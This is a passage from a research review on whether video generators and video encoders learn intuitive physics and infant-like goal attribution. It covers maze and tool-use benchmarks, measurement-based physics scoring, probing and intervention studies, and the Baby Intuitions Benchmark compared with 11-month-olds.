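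In one scored task, the model had to move a marker through a small maze without crossing the walls. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Each maze needs its own route, so Veo 3 could hardly have succeeded by replaying a stored clip. It must have combined what it had learned in new ways, and the difference between the two versions suggests this ability was improving quickly.

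The result doesn't show that Veo 3 had learned laws of motion. Solving a maze or finding edges requires little mechanics, and a success rate over ten attempts shows that the model can produce a right answer but not that it usually does. The service also uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating the video, and the language model may have solved some of the tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this by testing the language model Gemini alone on several tasks, including the mazes, and found that it couldn't reliably solve them from the picture.

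Kang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their models also improved on new combinations when the training data was more varied, and Veo 3's training data was presumably very varied. The two studies disagree only if "untrained" means unlike anything in the training data, and nobody outside Google can check whether that is true of Veo 3.

### Unusual tools and unstated consequences

The TailOR benchmark tests for the failures that case-based generalisation predicts. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with five tools. One is the usual tool, such as a hammer for a nail. Two are unusual but would work, such as a heavy book for the nail, and two can't work, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. A model that has learned what makes a tool effective should handle all five, while one that has learned what normally happens to nails and carrots should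 wrongly show the sponge cutting the carrot.

The table shows interaction accuracy, which is the percentage of checklist questions that a video satisfied. The questions covered the outcome, the use of the tool and the motion. The prompts in these tests didn't give the outcome. The first figure in each cell comes from people and the second from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that can't work |
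|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72 / 63 | 49 / 40 | 45 / 36 |
| Veo 3.1 | 80 / 61 | 47 / 48 | 42 / 34 |
| Wan 2.2 | 51 / 49 | 28 / 25 | 30 / 17 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47 / 45 | 34 / 23 | 20 / 22 |

All four models did much worse with unusual tools. In one typical failure, a soft object cracked a walnut on contact without deforming. Telling the models what should happen made little difference. Adding to the prompt that the unsuitable tool would fail raised the score people gave Sora 2 only from 45 to 47, so predicting the outcome isn't the only problem.

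Li and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise interactions. The results fit that conclusion, but people also rated the visual quality of Sora 2's videos lower when the tool was unsuitable (3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for usual tools). A model that has rarely seen a sponge pressed against a carrot may struggle to draw the scene, whatever it has learned about sponges. A fairer test would compare common and rare pairings that are equally easy to draw.

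*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models supply consequences that the instruction leaves out. For example, the instruction may say only that a person moves forward, while the starting image shows an object in the person's path. A loose object should move on contact, a flexible one should bend, and a rigid one should block the way. Another task covers processes over time, such as swinging, sliding and flowing. The benchmark has 1,474 cases, including tests of camera control and visual quality, and Yang and colleagues ran it on 20 models.

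Models that take keyboard-like actions moved the person more accurately than models that take written prompts, but the surroundings often didn't react. The prompted models produced better reactions but were worse at following complicated movements. No model did well in every respect. Only two of the action-controlled models could be run on the interaction tests, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model is limited. It does suggest that adding controls to a video model doesn't automatically teach it what the controlled movements should cause.

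### Measuring the physics directly

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test that takes measurements from the generated video itself. It can check, for example, whether a ball accelerates at the right rate, which neither a reference film nor a checklist can show. The team, from Einsia AI's Navers Lab and two Chinese universities, wrote 40 tasks on subjects from collisions and pendulums to melting ice and magnets. Each of eight models generated four videos per task from the same starting image. *PVBench*, published the same month, also relies on measurement and has 600 prompts and 46 dimensions.

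A generated video has no ruler in it and no reliable clock, so Gao and colleagues mostly test ratios in which the units cancel. Suppose someone throws a ball at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$, and it lands at the height it started from. Its greatest height $H$ and its range $R$ are

$$H = \frac{v^2 \sin^2\theta}{2g} \qquad R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

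For a throw at 45 degrees, the ratio of peak height to horizontal range is exactly one quarter, whatever the speed of the throw or the strength of gravity, $g$. A tracking program can measure both distances in pixels.

The test then converts most errors into scores with the formula $1/(1+|e|/a)$, where $e$ is the error and $a$ sets how strict the test is. For two pendulums, the squared ratio of the periods should equal the ratio of the lengths, so a pendulum four times as long as the other should take twice as long to swing. If it takes only 1.8 times as long in the video, the squared ratio is 3.24 instead of 4, an error of 19 per cent. With the test's setting of $a = 0.2$, the score is about 51 out of 100.

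Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that can process images, also gives each video a rating from 0 to 100 for whether the required objects and events are visible and continuous. This rating makes up 15 per cent of the total and the physics score makes up 85 per cent, but the physics score counts only if the rating is at least 80.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.8, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. The oldest-looking result was at the bottom, where CogVideoX 1.5 scored 18.8. The averages conceal enormous differences between tasks:

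| Task | Best score | Average or range for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid in connected vessels settles at one level | 99.0 | 93.1 to 98.2 |
| Two charged spheres push each other apart | 98.3 | MiniMax H3 97.2, the rest 15.0 or less |
| Floating ice melts without changing the water level | 95.6 | 15.0 or less |
| An object falls freely from rest | 34.5 | 18.0 to 34.4 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside it melts | 15.0 | 8.8 or less |

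In the last task, the water level should drop when the ice melts, because the stone displaces less water once it has sunk than it did while the ice held it up. All eight models got zero for physics on this task, and their few points came from the visibility rating. In some videos the ice never melted, so there was nothing to measure, and a zero therefore doesn't always mean that the model predicted the wrong water level.

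Free fall is more revealing, because every video passed the visibility check. A ball dropped from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7 over successive equal time intervals. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考* (2026), the balls from Seedance and Wan 2.2 fell at an almost constant speed. The models averaged 98.8 for visibility and 13.9 for physics. Their training videos certainly included many falling objects, and they generate a ball that falls smoothly and stays the same ball, but they don't reliably reproduce its acceleration.

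Infants can pass a test of gravity without knowing the proportion 1, 3, 5, 7, which most adults couldn't state. A ball that falls at constant speed violates physics, but it departs much less from intuitive physics than a ball that hovers. Gao and colleagues' test suits engineers who want to use a generator as a simulator, but a generator could score low on it and still produce videos that fit many of the expectations psychologists look for in infants.

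### How far automated judges agree with people

Many benchmarks use human ratings as their standard. VideoPhy-2, by Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025), has prompts about roughly 200 actions, many of them sports and other physical activities. People rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt and for physical common sense. On the harder actions, only 22 per cent of videos from the best model at the time scored at least 4 on both scales. Violations of the conservation of mass and momentum were especially common. The models tested are now well out of date.

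Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Bansal and colleagues also trained a model to predict them, and other teams use a general-purpose AI model to judge the videos. In WorldExam, GPT-5.5 receives ten frames from each video and answers yes or no to each question on a checklist, counting anything unclear as a failure. Ten frames from a five-second clip are about half a second apart, and an object falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames.

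These judges are also worse at recognising violations of physics than at recognising objects. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4 per cent of questions about objects in videos but only 64.6 per cent of questions about physics.

In the TailOR results, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave lower scores than people did, by as much as 19 points. Li and colleagues report strong agreement between the two on how the models rank, and both put Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 well ahead of the other two models. They disagreed about which of the leaders was better. With usual tools, people ranked Veo first and Gemini ranked Sora first, and with unusual tools that work, the order was reversed for both. Gemini's scores can evidently separate strong models from weak ones, but a gap of a few points between two good models means little.

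Gao and colleagues tested how often their measurements and Qwen's direct judgments agreed with people's judgments. In one test, people rated each video separately, and the researchers checked whether each method ranked pairs of videos in the same order as people's ratings. In the other, people chose between two videos directly. Both tests allowed ties, so guessing at random among the three answers would agree with people about a third of the time.

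| Agreement with a person's verdict | Measurement | Qwen's direct verdict | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 917 pairs, from single ratings | 51.6% | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Direct choice in 160 pairs | 53.1% | 45.6% | 58.5% |

Qwen's verdicts were only slightly better than chance, though a stronger model might do better. More surprisingly, two people often disagreed about which video was more physically correct (last column), so no automated method could match people closely on these videos.

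Agreement with people may also be the wrong standard for some of the tasks. Few viewers can see that a falling ball isn't accelerating, but a tracking program can detect it. Gao and colleagues tested their program on 480 simple animations that followed the laws exactly, and the average score was 97.5 out of 100. This supports the program's measurements on clean images. But generated videos have blurred edges and objects that change shape, so the program may sometimes lower a video's score because of a tracking error rather than bad physics.

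## Do video models encode more physics than their videos show?

A video model may generate a video of a ball falling at constant speed even though the model's internal activity contains accurate information about the fall. If so, tests on generated videos underestimate what the model has learned, and engineers could improve the videos by making better use of that information. In 2026, several research groups used probes to look for such information.

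### Running a generator backwards

V-JEPA takes a finished clip as input, so recording its activity is easy. A diffusion generator makes its clip from noise, so a researcher who wants to know how it handles a particular clip, such as one of a ball vanishing behind a wall, doesn't know which noise to start from. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* therefore runs the sampler in reverse, from the clip back to noise, and records the network's activity along the way.

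Let $t$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished compressed video). At each step the network outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, which is how the array $z$ should change, and the sampler moves a distance $h$ along it:

$$z_{t+h} = z_t + h\, v_\theta(z_t, t)$$

To undo this step exactly, the sampler would need the velocity at $z_t$, which is the point it is trying to find. The researchers use the velocity at the point they already have:

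$$z_t \approx z_{t+h} - h\, v_\theta(z_{t+h}, t+h)$$

Suppose $z$ were a single number and its velocity always equalled its value. A forward step of 0.1 takes 1 to 1.1, and the approximate reversal gives 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99. A step of 0.5 takes 1 to 1.5, and the reversal gives 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Smaller steps stay closer to the true path, and the paper shows that the bound on the total error shrinks in proportion to the step size. The main experiments use 100 steps. Running the sampler forward again from the recovered noise reproduced the original clip with minor flaws.

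The researchers applied this to three open generators, CogVideoX, LTX-Video and a small version of Wan. Each network has 28 or 30 blocks that process the video in sequence. They averaged each block's activity over all positions and frames, which left between 1,536 and 2,048 numbers per clip. They then trained a linear probe on 60 per cent of the clips to distinguish possible clips from impossible ones, and tested it on the rest.

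### What the probes could read

Probes on Wan halfway along the path classified 81.27 per cent of clips from IntPhys and InfLevel correctly, compared with 71.36 per cent for the large version of V-JEPA 2. Average accuracy was higher for all three generators than for either size of V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE. The probes classified each clip on its own rather than in pairs.

Probes on the compressed video before it entered the network did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the network constructs the physical signal. But the decoder can rebuild the clip from the compressed video, so the compressed video must already contain whatever makes the clip impossible. The network rearranges this information so that a weighted sum can detect it, which is still notable because nothing in the training penalty requires it.

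The lead over V-JEPA 2 is less certain, because these figures are averages over all blocks. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found that probes on V-JEPA 2 stay near chance for roughly the first third of the network, which lowers its average, and then rise to between 85 and 95 per cent on IntPhys. Wan's best block reached 88.9 per cent, so the two models may be about equal at their best. On IntPhys 2, every model in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, and the generators had no overall lead.

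The result also depends on the step size. With 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy on Wan fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the recovered noise still reproduced the clip with little loss of quality. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and a more accurate method of taking each step restored some of it at 20 steps. The researchers infer that the physical information lies in the exact path between noise and video, not in its endpoints. A more mundane possibility is that large steps put the network in states unlike those it met in training, where its activity is less orderly. Under either explanation, a researcher who reverses the sampler in too few steps could wrongly conclude that a generator encodes no physics.

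Probes could also recover quantities. The researchers used Kang and colleagues' simulated clips of a ball following a parabola, and trained probes to predict the ball's starting position and speed. $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was at least 0.99 for position in all three generators. For speed it was 0.88 in Wan and about 0.99 in the other two. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did equally well. This is weak evidence that the generators encode physics, because a simple probe might succeed on the raw frames when they show only a ball on a plain background, and the paper compares the generators only with other networks, not with the raw frames.

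### A study that ranked the generator last

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues probed three versions of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and LTX-Video. They used IntPhys 2 and part of Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a benchmark by Benno Krojer and colleagues. Each MVP item has one question and two very similar videos with opposite answers, so a model that relies on the scenery will get one wrong. Punzo and colleagues kept the 4,943 pairs whose question is whether an event is physically plausible. Of these, 2,729 come from InfLevel, 2,042 from GRASP and 172 from IntPhys.

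The researchers trained three kinds of probe. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, used averaged activity. The strongest, an attentive probe, receives the activity for each position and time separately and learns which parts to combine.

The table gives the percentage correct at each model's best depth. An MVP pair counts as correct only if the probe labels both videos correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. An IntPhys 2 scene counts as correct only if both its possible clips score higher than both its impossible ones, so a random ranking would score about 17 per cent.

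| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

LTX-Video came last on both benchmarks with the attentive probe, but with the linear probe it came first on MVP and second on IntPhys 2. So where the two studies used the same kind of probe, they broadly agree that a generator's activity is at least as easy to read as an encoder's. They differ on how much more a stronger probe can extract. The encoders gained a great deal from the attentive probe, while LTX-Video gained less on MVP and nothing on IntPhys 2.

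The IntPhys 2 ranking is unreliable because the test part has only 51 scenes, so each scene changes a score by about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2's score of 66.0 has a standard deviation of 11.8 over three training runs. The MVP test part is more reliable, with 989 pairs. LTX-Video also had more chances to do well, since Punzo and colleagues could pick its best result from 40 combinations of depth and noise level, compared with four depths for each encoder. Its narrow lead with linear probes is therefore less impressive, and its last place with the attentive probe counts more heavily against it.

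The studies differ in several other ways:

| | *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | IntPhys, InfLevel, IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, MVP |
| Frames per clip for generators | 81 or 97 | 16 |
| Generator's activity | Recorded while reversing the sampler | Recorded at ten set noise levels |
| Depths | Every block | Four per model |
| Probes | Linear | Linear, small network, attentive |
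| Score | Mainly single clips | Whole pairs or sets of four |

The difference in scoring makes the results look further apart than they are. If a probe labels 71 per cent of clips correctly and its errors are independent, it gets both clips right in about half of all pairs (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). LTX-Video's 50.2 per cent on MVP would therefore correspond to a single-clip accuracy of about 71 per cent, which is not far below the accuracies in the other study. More than half of the MVP pairs also come from a benchmark that both studies used. Using only 16 frames may lower the score too, since a brief violation can fall between two of them. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

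### Shuffled and frozen frames

A probe might identify impossible clips by their appearance, without using any information about motion. To check this, Punzo and colleagues kept the trained probes and gave the models altered clips. They shuffled the frames in one test and repeated a single random frame for the whole clip in the other.

On MVP, shuffling the frames lowered the small-network probes' scores by 25 to 48 percentage points, and using a single frame lowered them by 58 to 87 points. LTX-Video's attentive probe lost 49 points from shuffling, more than any encoder's. Using a single frame also hurt scores throughout IntPhys 2, so a still picture isn't enough to find the answer. But the effect of shuffling was much more uneven there, and V-JEPA 2.1's linear and attentive probes lost nothing.

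That null result is easier to interpret than the drops. If a probe does just as well with the frames out of order, it can't have relied on how an object moved from one moment to the next. A drop could mean that the probe relied on motion, but the probe might also fail just because shuffled clips are unlike anything in its training. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports no test with shuffled frames, so its high accuracies could also rest partly on cues that don't depend on frame order.

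### Where physics appears inside V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found the sharp rise in accuracy a third of the way through V-JEPA 2 in all three sizes it tested, and also in the largest VideoMAE-v2. Accuracy is highest in the middle of the network and declines towards the output. The generators' best blocks were also well inside the network, at block 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video.

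To find what changes at this depth, the researchers made clips of a single ball rolling at a known speed and in a known direction. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction only from about a third of the way into the network. The ability to detect shuffled frames appeared at about the same depth, while performance on object counting and image classification did not jump there. This suggests that the network starts to combine information across time at that depth, an ability that physical judgements need but that isn't specific to physics.

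If V-JEPA 2 worked like a physics simulator, it would presumably use its estimate of direction to judge whether an event is possible. The researchers tested this by comparing the patterns of activity that the two sets of probes relied on, and found that they overlapped no more than random patterns of the same size would. V-JEPA 2 therefore seems to hold separate information for separate tasks, at least in a form linear probes can read.

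### Why untrained surprise is stronger evidence

Garrido and colleagues never showed V-JEPA an event labelled impossible. Its prediction was fixed before they compared it with the rest of the clip, so a higher surprise score reflects something the model had learned from ordinary video. A probe, by contrast, is trained on many labelled examples of the same kinds of violations it is tested on, and it can use any cue that separates possible events from impossible ones. Suppose an experimenter rewarded a baby for pressing a button whenever an event was impossible, and after a few hundred trials the baby got most of them right. This would show that the baby can tell the events apart, but not that it had expected the ordinary outcome.

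Probes can also learn the task themselves. In one experiment, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* trained a new predictor from scratch on the output of each V-JEPA 2 layer, then scored IntPhys clips by the predictor's surprise. The predictor did well even on the first layer, where simple probes were near chance. The researchers think it was learning what the layer lacked. The attentive probe of Punzo and colleagues is much smaller, but the same worry applies to its 95 per cent on MVP. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled within each pair or scene, its scores fell to around chance or below. This shows that its high score depends on correct labels, but the probe could still have learned from those labels to detect a shortcut.

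The still-image networks that Internò and colleagues tested in *GEOPHYS* scored about 60 per cent on IntPhys 2, which shows how easily a shortcut can work. Those scores are within the range that trained probes reached on the generators, though the comparison is loose because the still-image scores come from pairs of clips. Neither of the two probing studies included a network trained only on photographs, so it is hard to say how much of what the probes detect comes from having learned about motion.

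*GEOPHYS* also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. A linear probe on the features of one image network, DINOv3, scored 55.5 per cent, while the untrained measure of the path that its encodings follow scored 60.5 per cent. The probe evidently missed information that the other method could find in the same features.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

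A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so two of the studies also altered the network's activity.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, the researchers disturb one block at a time by adding noise to its output $\mathbf{h}$ at every step of generation:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, \sigma(\mathbf{h})\, \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise, $\sigma(\mathbf{h})$ scales it to the block's usual activity, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The researchers then reverse the finished video, use the trained probes to score how implausible it looks, and compare the score with that of a video generated from the same starting noise without interference.

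In Wan, adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 did the most damage, though probes read plausibility best at block 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, and LTX-Video was sensitive near both ends. The researchers suggest that physical structure enters early and becomes easy to read only later. But noise in an early block passes through every later block and may degrade the whole image, and the paper reports no check on whether the disturbed videos looked worse in general. The experiment does show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which blocks matter most for the result.

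The interventions on V-JEPA 2 are more selective. The researchers stopped layers about a third of the way through the model from combining information across nearby moments. Probe accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent, while accuracy on image classification fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 per cent. Physical judgements therefore depend far more on this short-range processing than object recognition does.

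They also tried to change the ball's direction in the network's activity. Altering one pattern at a time left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target on average, while altering dozens together brought it within half a degree. This explains why simple steering may fail even when the network encodes the direction. But they again measured success with a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would have predicted a different future for the ball.

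Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, come closer to testing whether a generator encodes more physics than its videos show, because they used generated videos that people had rated for physical plausibility. They added noise directly to each video, without reversing the sampler, and recorded CogVideoX's activity. The best linear probe of this activity reached an AUC of 0.638. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen plausible video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen implausible one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on one generator's videos and tested on another's averaged only 0.538, which suggests that they had mostly learned to detect flaws specific to one generator and had learned little about physics in general.

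*The Invisible Hand of Physics* argues that adding noise directly weakens the signal by taking the network off its usual path. This may be true, but human ratings of varied generated videos are also a much noisier target than matched clips from a simulator.

Tang and colleagues then trained a somewhat stronger probe for each of three generators on that generator's own videos. The probes had AUCs of 0.684 for the smaller CogVideoX, 0.660 for the larger one and 0.657 for Wan. Yuan and colleagues' denoising loss, which needs no training, scored 0.554, 0.488 and 0.627 on the same videos. So a generator's activity contains some information about which of its own videos people will find implausible, and the denoising loss misses part of it. The evidence is weak for the smaller CogVideoX, which had only about 50 test videos, and the researchers used those same videos to decide when to stop training.

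If a model encodes more physics than its videos show, using that information during generation should improve the videos. One method started four videos from different noise and dropped those with the lowest probe scores partway through. The smaller CogVideoX scored 0.515 with this method on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical laws, compared with a published score of 0.370 for ordinary generation. Dropping videos at random gave 0.490, so the probe itself added only 0.025. The rest of the gain must come from something else, such as a difference in how the two teams ran or scored the test, because a random choice among four videos should be no better on average than a single video.

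The other method nudges the half-finished video in whatever direction raises the probe's score. Combined with selection, it raised the larger CogVideoX from 0.363 to 0.496, while selection alone reached 0.365. It had no measurable effect on Wan, where GPT-4o judged it tied with the ordinary video on 157 of 160 prompts. The gain on CogVideoX shows that an outside program can use the information the probe reads. It doesn't show that the generator was already using that information, and it suggests that the generator wasn't using it fully.

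A useful signal can also come from outside the generator. Internò and colleagues had the video generator MAGI-1 produce 16 continuations of each Physics-IQ clip and used their still-image networks to choose one. This raised the score from 50.0 to 64.5, slightly above the 62.3 reached by using V-JEPA 2's surprise to choose from the same candidates. These figures need confirmation, because the paper lists identical motion-overlap scores for three other generators, which is probably a reporting error. If the figures are correct, networks trained only on still images can pick out the more physically realistic videos about as well as V-JEPA 2 can.

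## Can neural networks pass infants' tests of goal attribution?

Researchers can use surprise scores for agents as well as objects, but the model first needs some evidence of what the agent wants. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) provides that evidence in short animations modelled on infant experiments. The animations show a flat grid from above, where plain shapes without eyes or limbs move around as agents and other shapes serve as objects, barriers and tools.

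Each episode begins with eight familiarisation trials, in which the agent behaves consistently. The ninth trial has either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in the physics tests, a network has to rank the two endings by surprise, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

### Swapped objects and needless detours

The preference task is a version of Woodward's two-toy experiment. Suppose an agent can go to a heart or a bottle. In all eight familiarisation trials it goes to the heart, which is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent travels to the heart in its new location. In the unexpected ending, it takes its old path and arrives at the bottle. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier trials, so a network that only predicts repeated movements will get the pair wrong.

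The efficient-agent task adapts the experiment with the jumping circle. An agent repeatedly takes the shortest route around a barrier to reach an object. The barrier then disappears or moves, and the agent either takes the new shortest route (the expected ending) or repeats the old detour (the unexpected ending). The detour takes longer, so some episodes place the object closer to the agent in the unexpected ending to make both endings equally long.

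The other four tasks follow the same plan:

| Task | Familiarisation | Expected ending | Unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | An agent always picks the same one of two objects | A new agent picks the other object | The original agent picks the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | An agent always picks the same one of two objects | It picks the other object when barriers enclose its favourite | It picks the other object when it could reach its favourite |
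| Inefficient agent | An agent takes either needless detours or efficient routes | An agent that always took detours takes another | An agent that was always efficient takes a detour |
| Instrumental action | An agent fetches a key, removes a green barrier and goes to an object | It goes straight to the object when the barrier isn't in the way | It fetches the key anyway |

Gandhi and colleagues also supply 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings, so a network can't learn from examples what an unexpected ending looks like. They deliberately left out some combinations of events. In 10,000 episodes, an agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects, but both objects are right beside the agent. In another 10,000, an agent has to travel, but there is only one object. To pass the preference task, a network has to combine what it learned from both sets and predict that an agent will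 travel to the object it prefers.

The efficiency task requires less of a network. Agents in the training episodes take efficient routes thousands of times, so a network can pass by learning that these shapes take the shortest route to an object, without using the familiarisation trials.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small networks. Two predict the agent's next move, one from an unordered set of its earlier moves and the other from those moves in order. The third predicts the next frame of the video. The researchers scored surprise as the largest prediction error at any one step because this gave better results than the average error.

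### Eleven-month-olds and three networks

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter who timed how long the infants looked didn't know which ending was on the screen. The first experiment used only the preference and efficient-agent tasks, with 24 infants for each. The second was preregistered and used all six tasks with 58 infants. Each task included 47 to 49 infants, and 32 infants completed all six.

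The table gives the infants' results from the second experiment and the networks' accuracy on the full benchmark. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no tendency to look longer at either ending.

| Task | Infants looked longer at | Moves in a jumble, % correct | Moves in order, % correct | Next frame, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
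| Preference | Unexpected ending (p = 0.049) | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Several agents | Neither (p = 0.071) | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | Neither (p = 0.891) | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient agent | Unexpected ending (p = 0.008) | 96.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Inefficient agent | Neither (p = 0.119) | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental action | Neither (p = 0.853) | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

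Infants therefore passed two of the six tasks, the same two as in the first experiment. The efficiency result is stronger. The preference result was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 both times (p = 0.040 and 0.049), although it agrees with a good deal of earlier research.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the failures. In the task with several agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. The inaccessible-goal task rearranged the barriers, so infants may have taken the scene for a different place, where the agent's old preference need not apply. The key was also unfamiliar, whereas infants in earlier studies of tool use had seen a cloth pulled to bring a toy closer, or had tried out a new tool themselves. These explanations are reasonable, but this experiment cannot show whether they are right.

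In the inefficient-agent task, infants watched an agent take needless detours, then saw it either go straight to the object or take another detour. They did not look reliably longer at either ending, but this result also did not differ reliably from their result with the efficient agent. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has been inefficient. The lack of a reliable difference between the two results is weak evidence for this, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

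None of the networks passed the preference task. The network that received moves in no particular order chose the wrong ending in about three-quarters of pairs, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. Woodward designed her experiment to detect this mistake. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of its earlier choices. For the network that received moves in order, the problem may have started in training, where it was already much worse than its simpler counterpart at predicting choices between two objects.

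All three did very well on the efficient-agent task. But when Gandhi and colleagues rendered the same scenes in three dimensions and retrained the network that predicts frames, its accuracy fell from over 99 per cent to 66 per cent on one version of the task and 75 per cent on the other. They attribute this drop to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth pixel by pixel.

The scores on inaccessible goals probably reflect a shortcut. A network may have learned only that agents go to objects they can reach. If barriers enclose one object, it will confidently predict that the agent will go to the other. If both objects are accessible, it has to divide its prediction between them, so its error will be higher whichever one the agent chooses. The network can therefore get the pair of trials right without having learned which object the agent preferred.

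Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern of looking across the six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical model that found both endings in each pair equally surprising would have had a distance of only 0.143. This comparison is rather unfair to the networks, because infants' looking times vary a lot. Their average preferences are therefore small on the standardised scale, and a network that is almost always right about efficiency counts as a poor match.

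The benchmark's correct answers are based on what earlier experiments suggested infants should expect. Infants who watched these animations gave those answers on only two tasks, so a model with a perfect score would not be behaving like an 11-month-old.

### A transformer that tracks what moves

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tried a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. Episodes can last up to two minutes, and relating every part of every frame would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers kept only the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous one. Because little besides the agent moves in these animations, these patches roughly trace the agent's path.

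They also trained the network to predict both the next frame and the agent's next position, and used only the error in position as its surprise score. They therefore specified which shape was the agent and focused the network on movement, but the network had to learn how an agent's past choices relate to its next one.

The network got 82.1 per cent of the preference pairs right. To see how, Hein and Diepold removed one patch at a time from the familiarisation trials. In 52.6 per cent of cases, the patch that mattered most came from the last two frames of a trial, when the agent reaches its object. The network did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight.

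A network could use the end of a trial to infer an agent's preference, or merely to associate the agent with the last object it touched. Luo and Baillargeon's test with a single object distinguished these possibilities in infants, but the benchmark has no such task, so the transformer's success is compatible with either explanation.

On instrumental actions, the transformer scored 92.6 per cent, but its predicted frames show that it hadn't learned what the key does. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, even when the agent was far from it. It also often predicted that the green barrier would disappear late in the episode, even when nobody had used the key. In the training episodes, the key was always beside the agent and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal, so the network had learned when these things happened instead of what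 caused them.

Hein and Diepold break this score down in *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*. The transformer was right 98.7 per cent of the time when there was no barrier, but 82.1 per cent when the agent sometimes needed the key. The second figure depends on averaging the error over the trial. It falls to 64.2 per cent when the largest single error is used instead, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

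On the task with several agents, the transformer did no better than chance, and in 27.9 per cent of cases it drew the familiar agent in place of the new one. On the inefficient-agent task it scored 29.5 per cent, because its surprise was slightly higher when an agent that had always taken detours took another. Hein and Diepold point out that expecting efficiency from every agent is closer to what Stojnić and colleagues inferred about infants. But they also suggest that the extra surprise may arise because the training episodes contained no inefficient agents.

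The researchers then trained probes to read the positions of agents, goals, keys and locks from the transformer's activity. The probes were more accurate in deeper layers, and less accurate for goals than for the others. But most training episodes contain only one object, so a probe could locate the goal just by finding the object. Its accuracy therefore can't show that the network represents the object as something the agent wants.

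### A model with planning built in

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and programmed in a theory of agents. Their model uses inverse planning, with the same kind of formula for how reliably an agent picks low-effort actions. It also gives each agent preferences and an efficiency, $\beta$, which carry over from one trial to the next.

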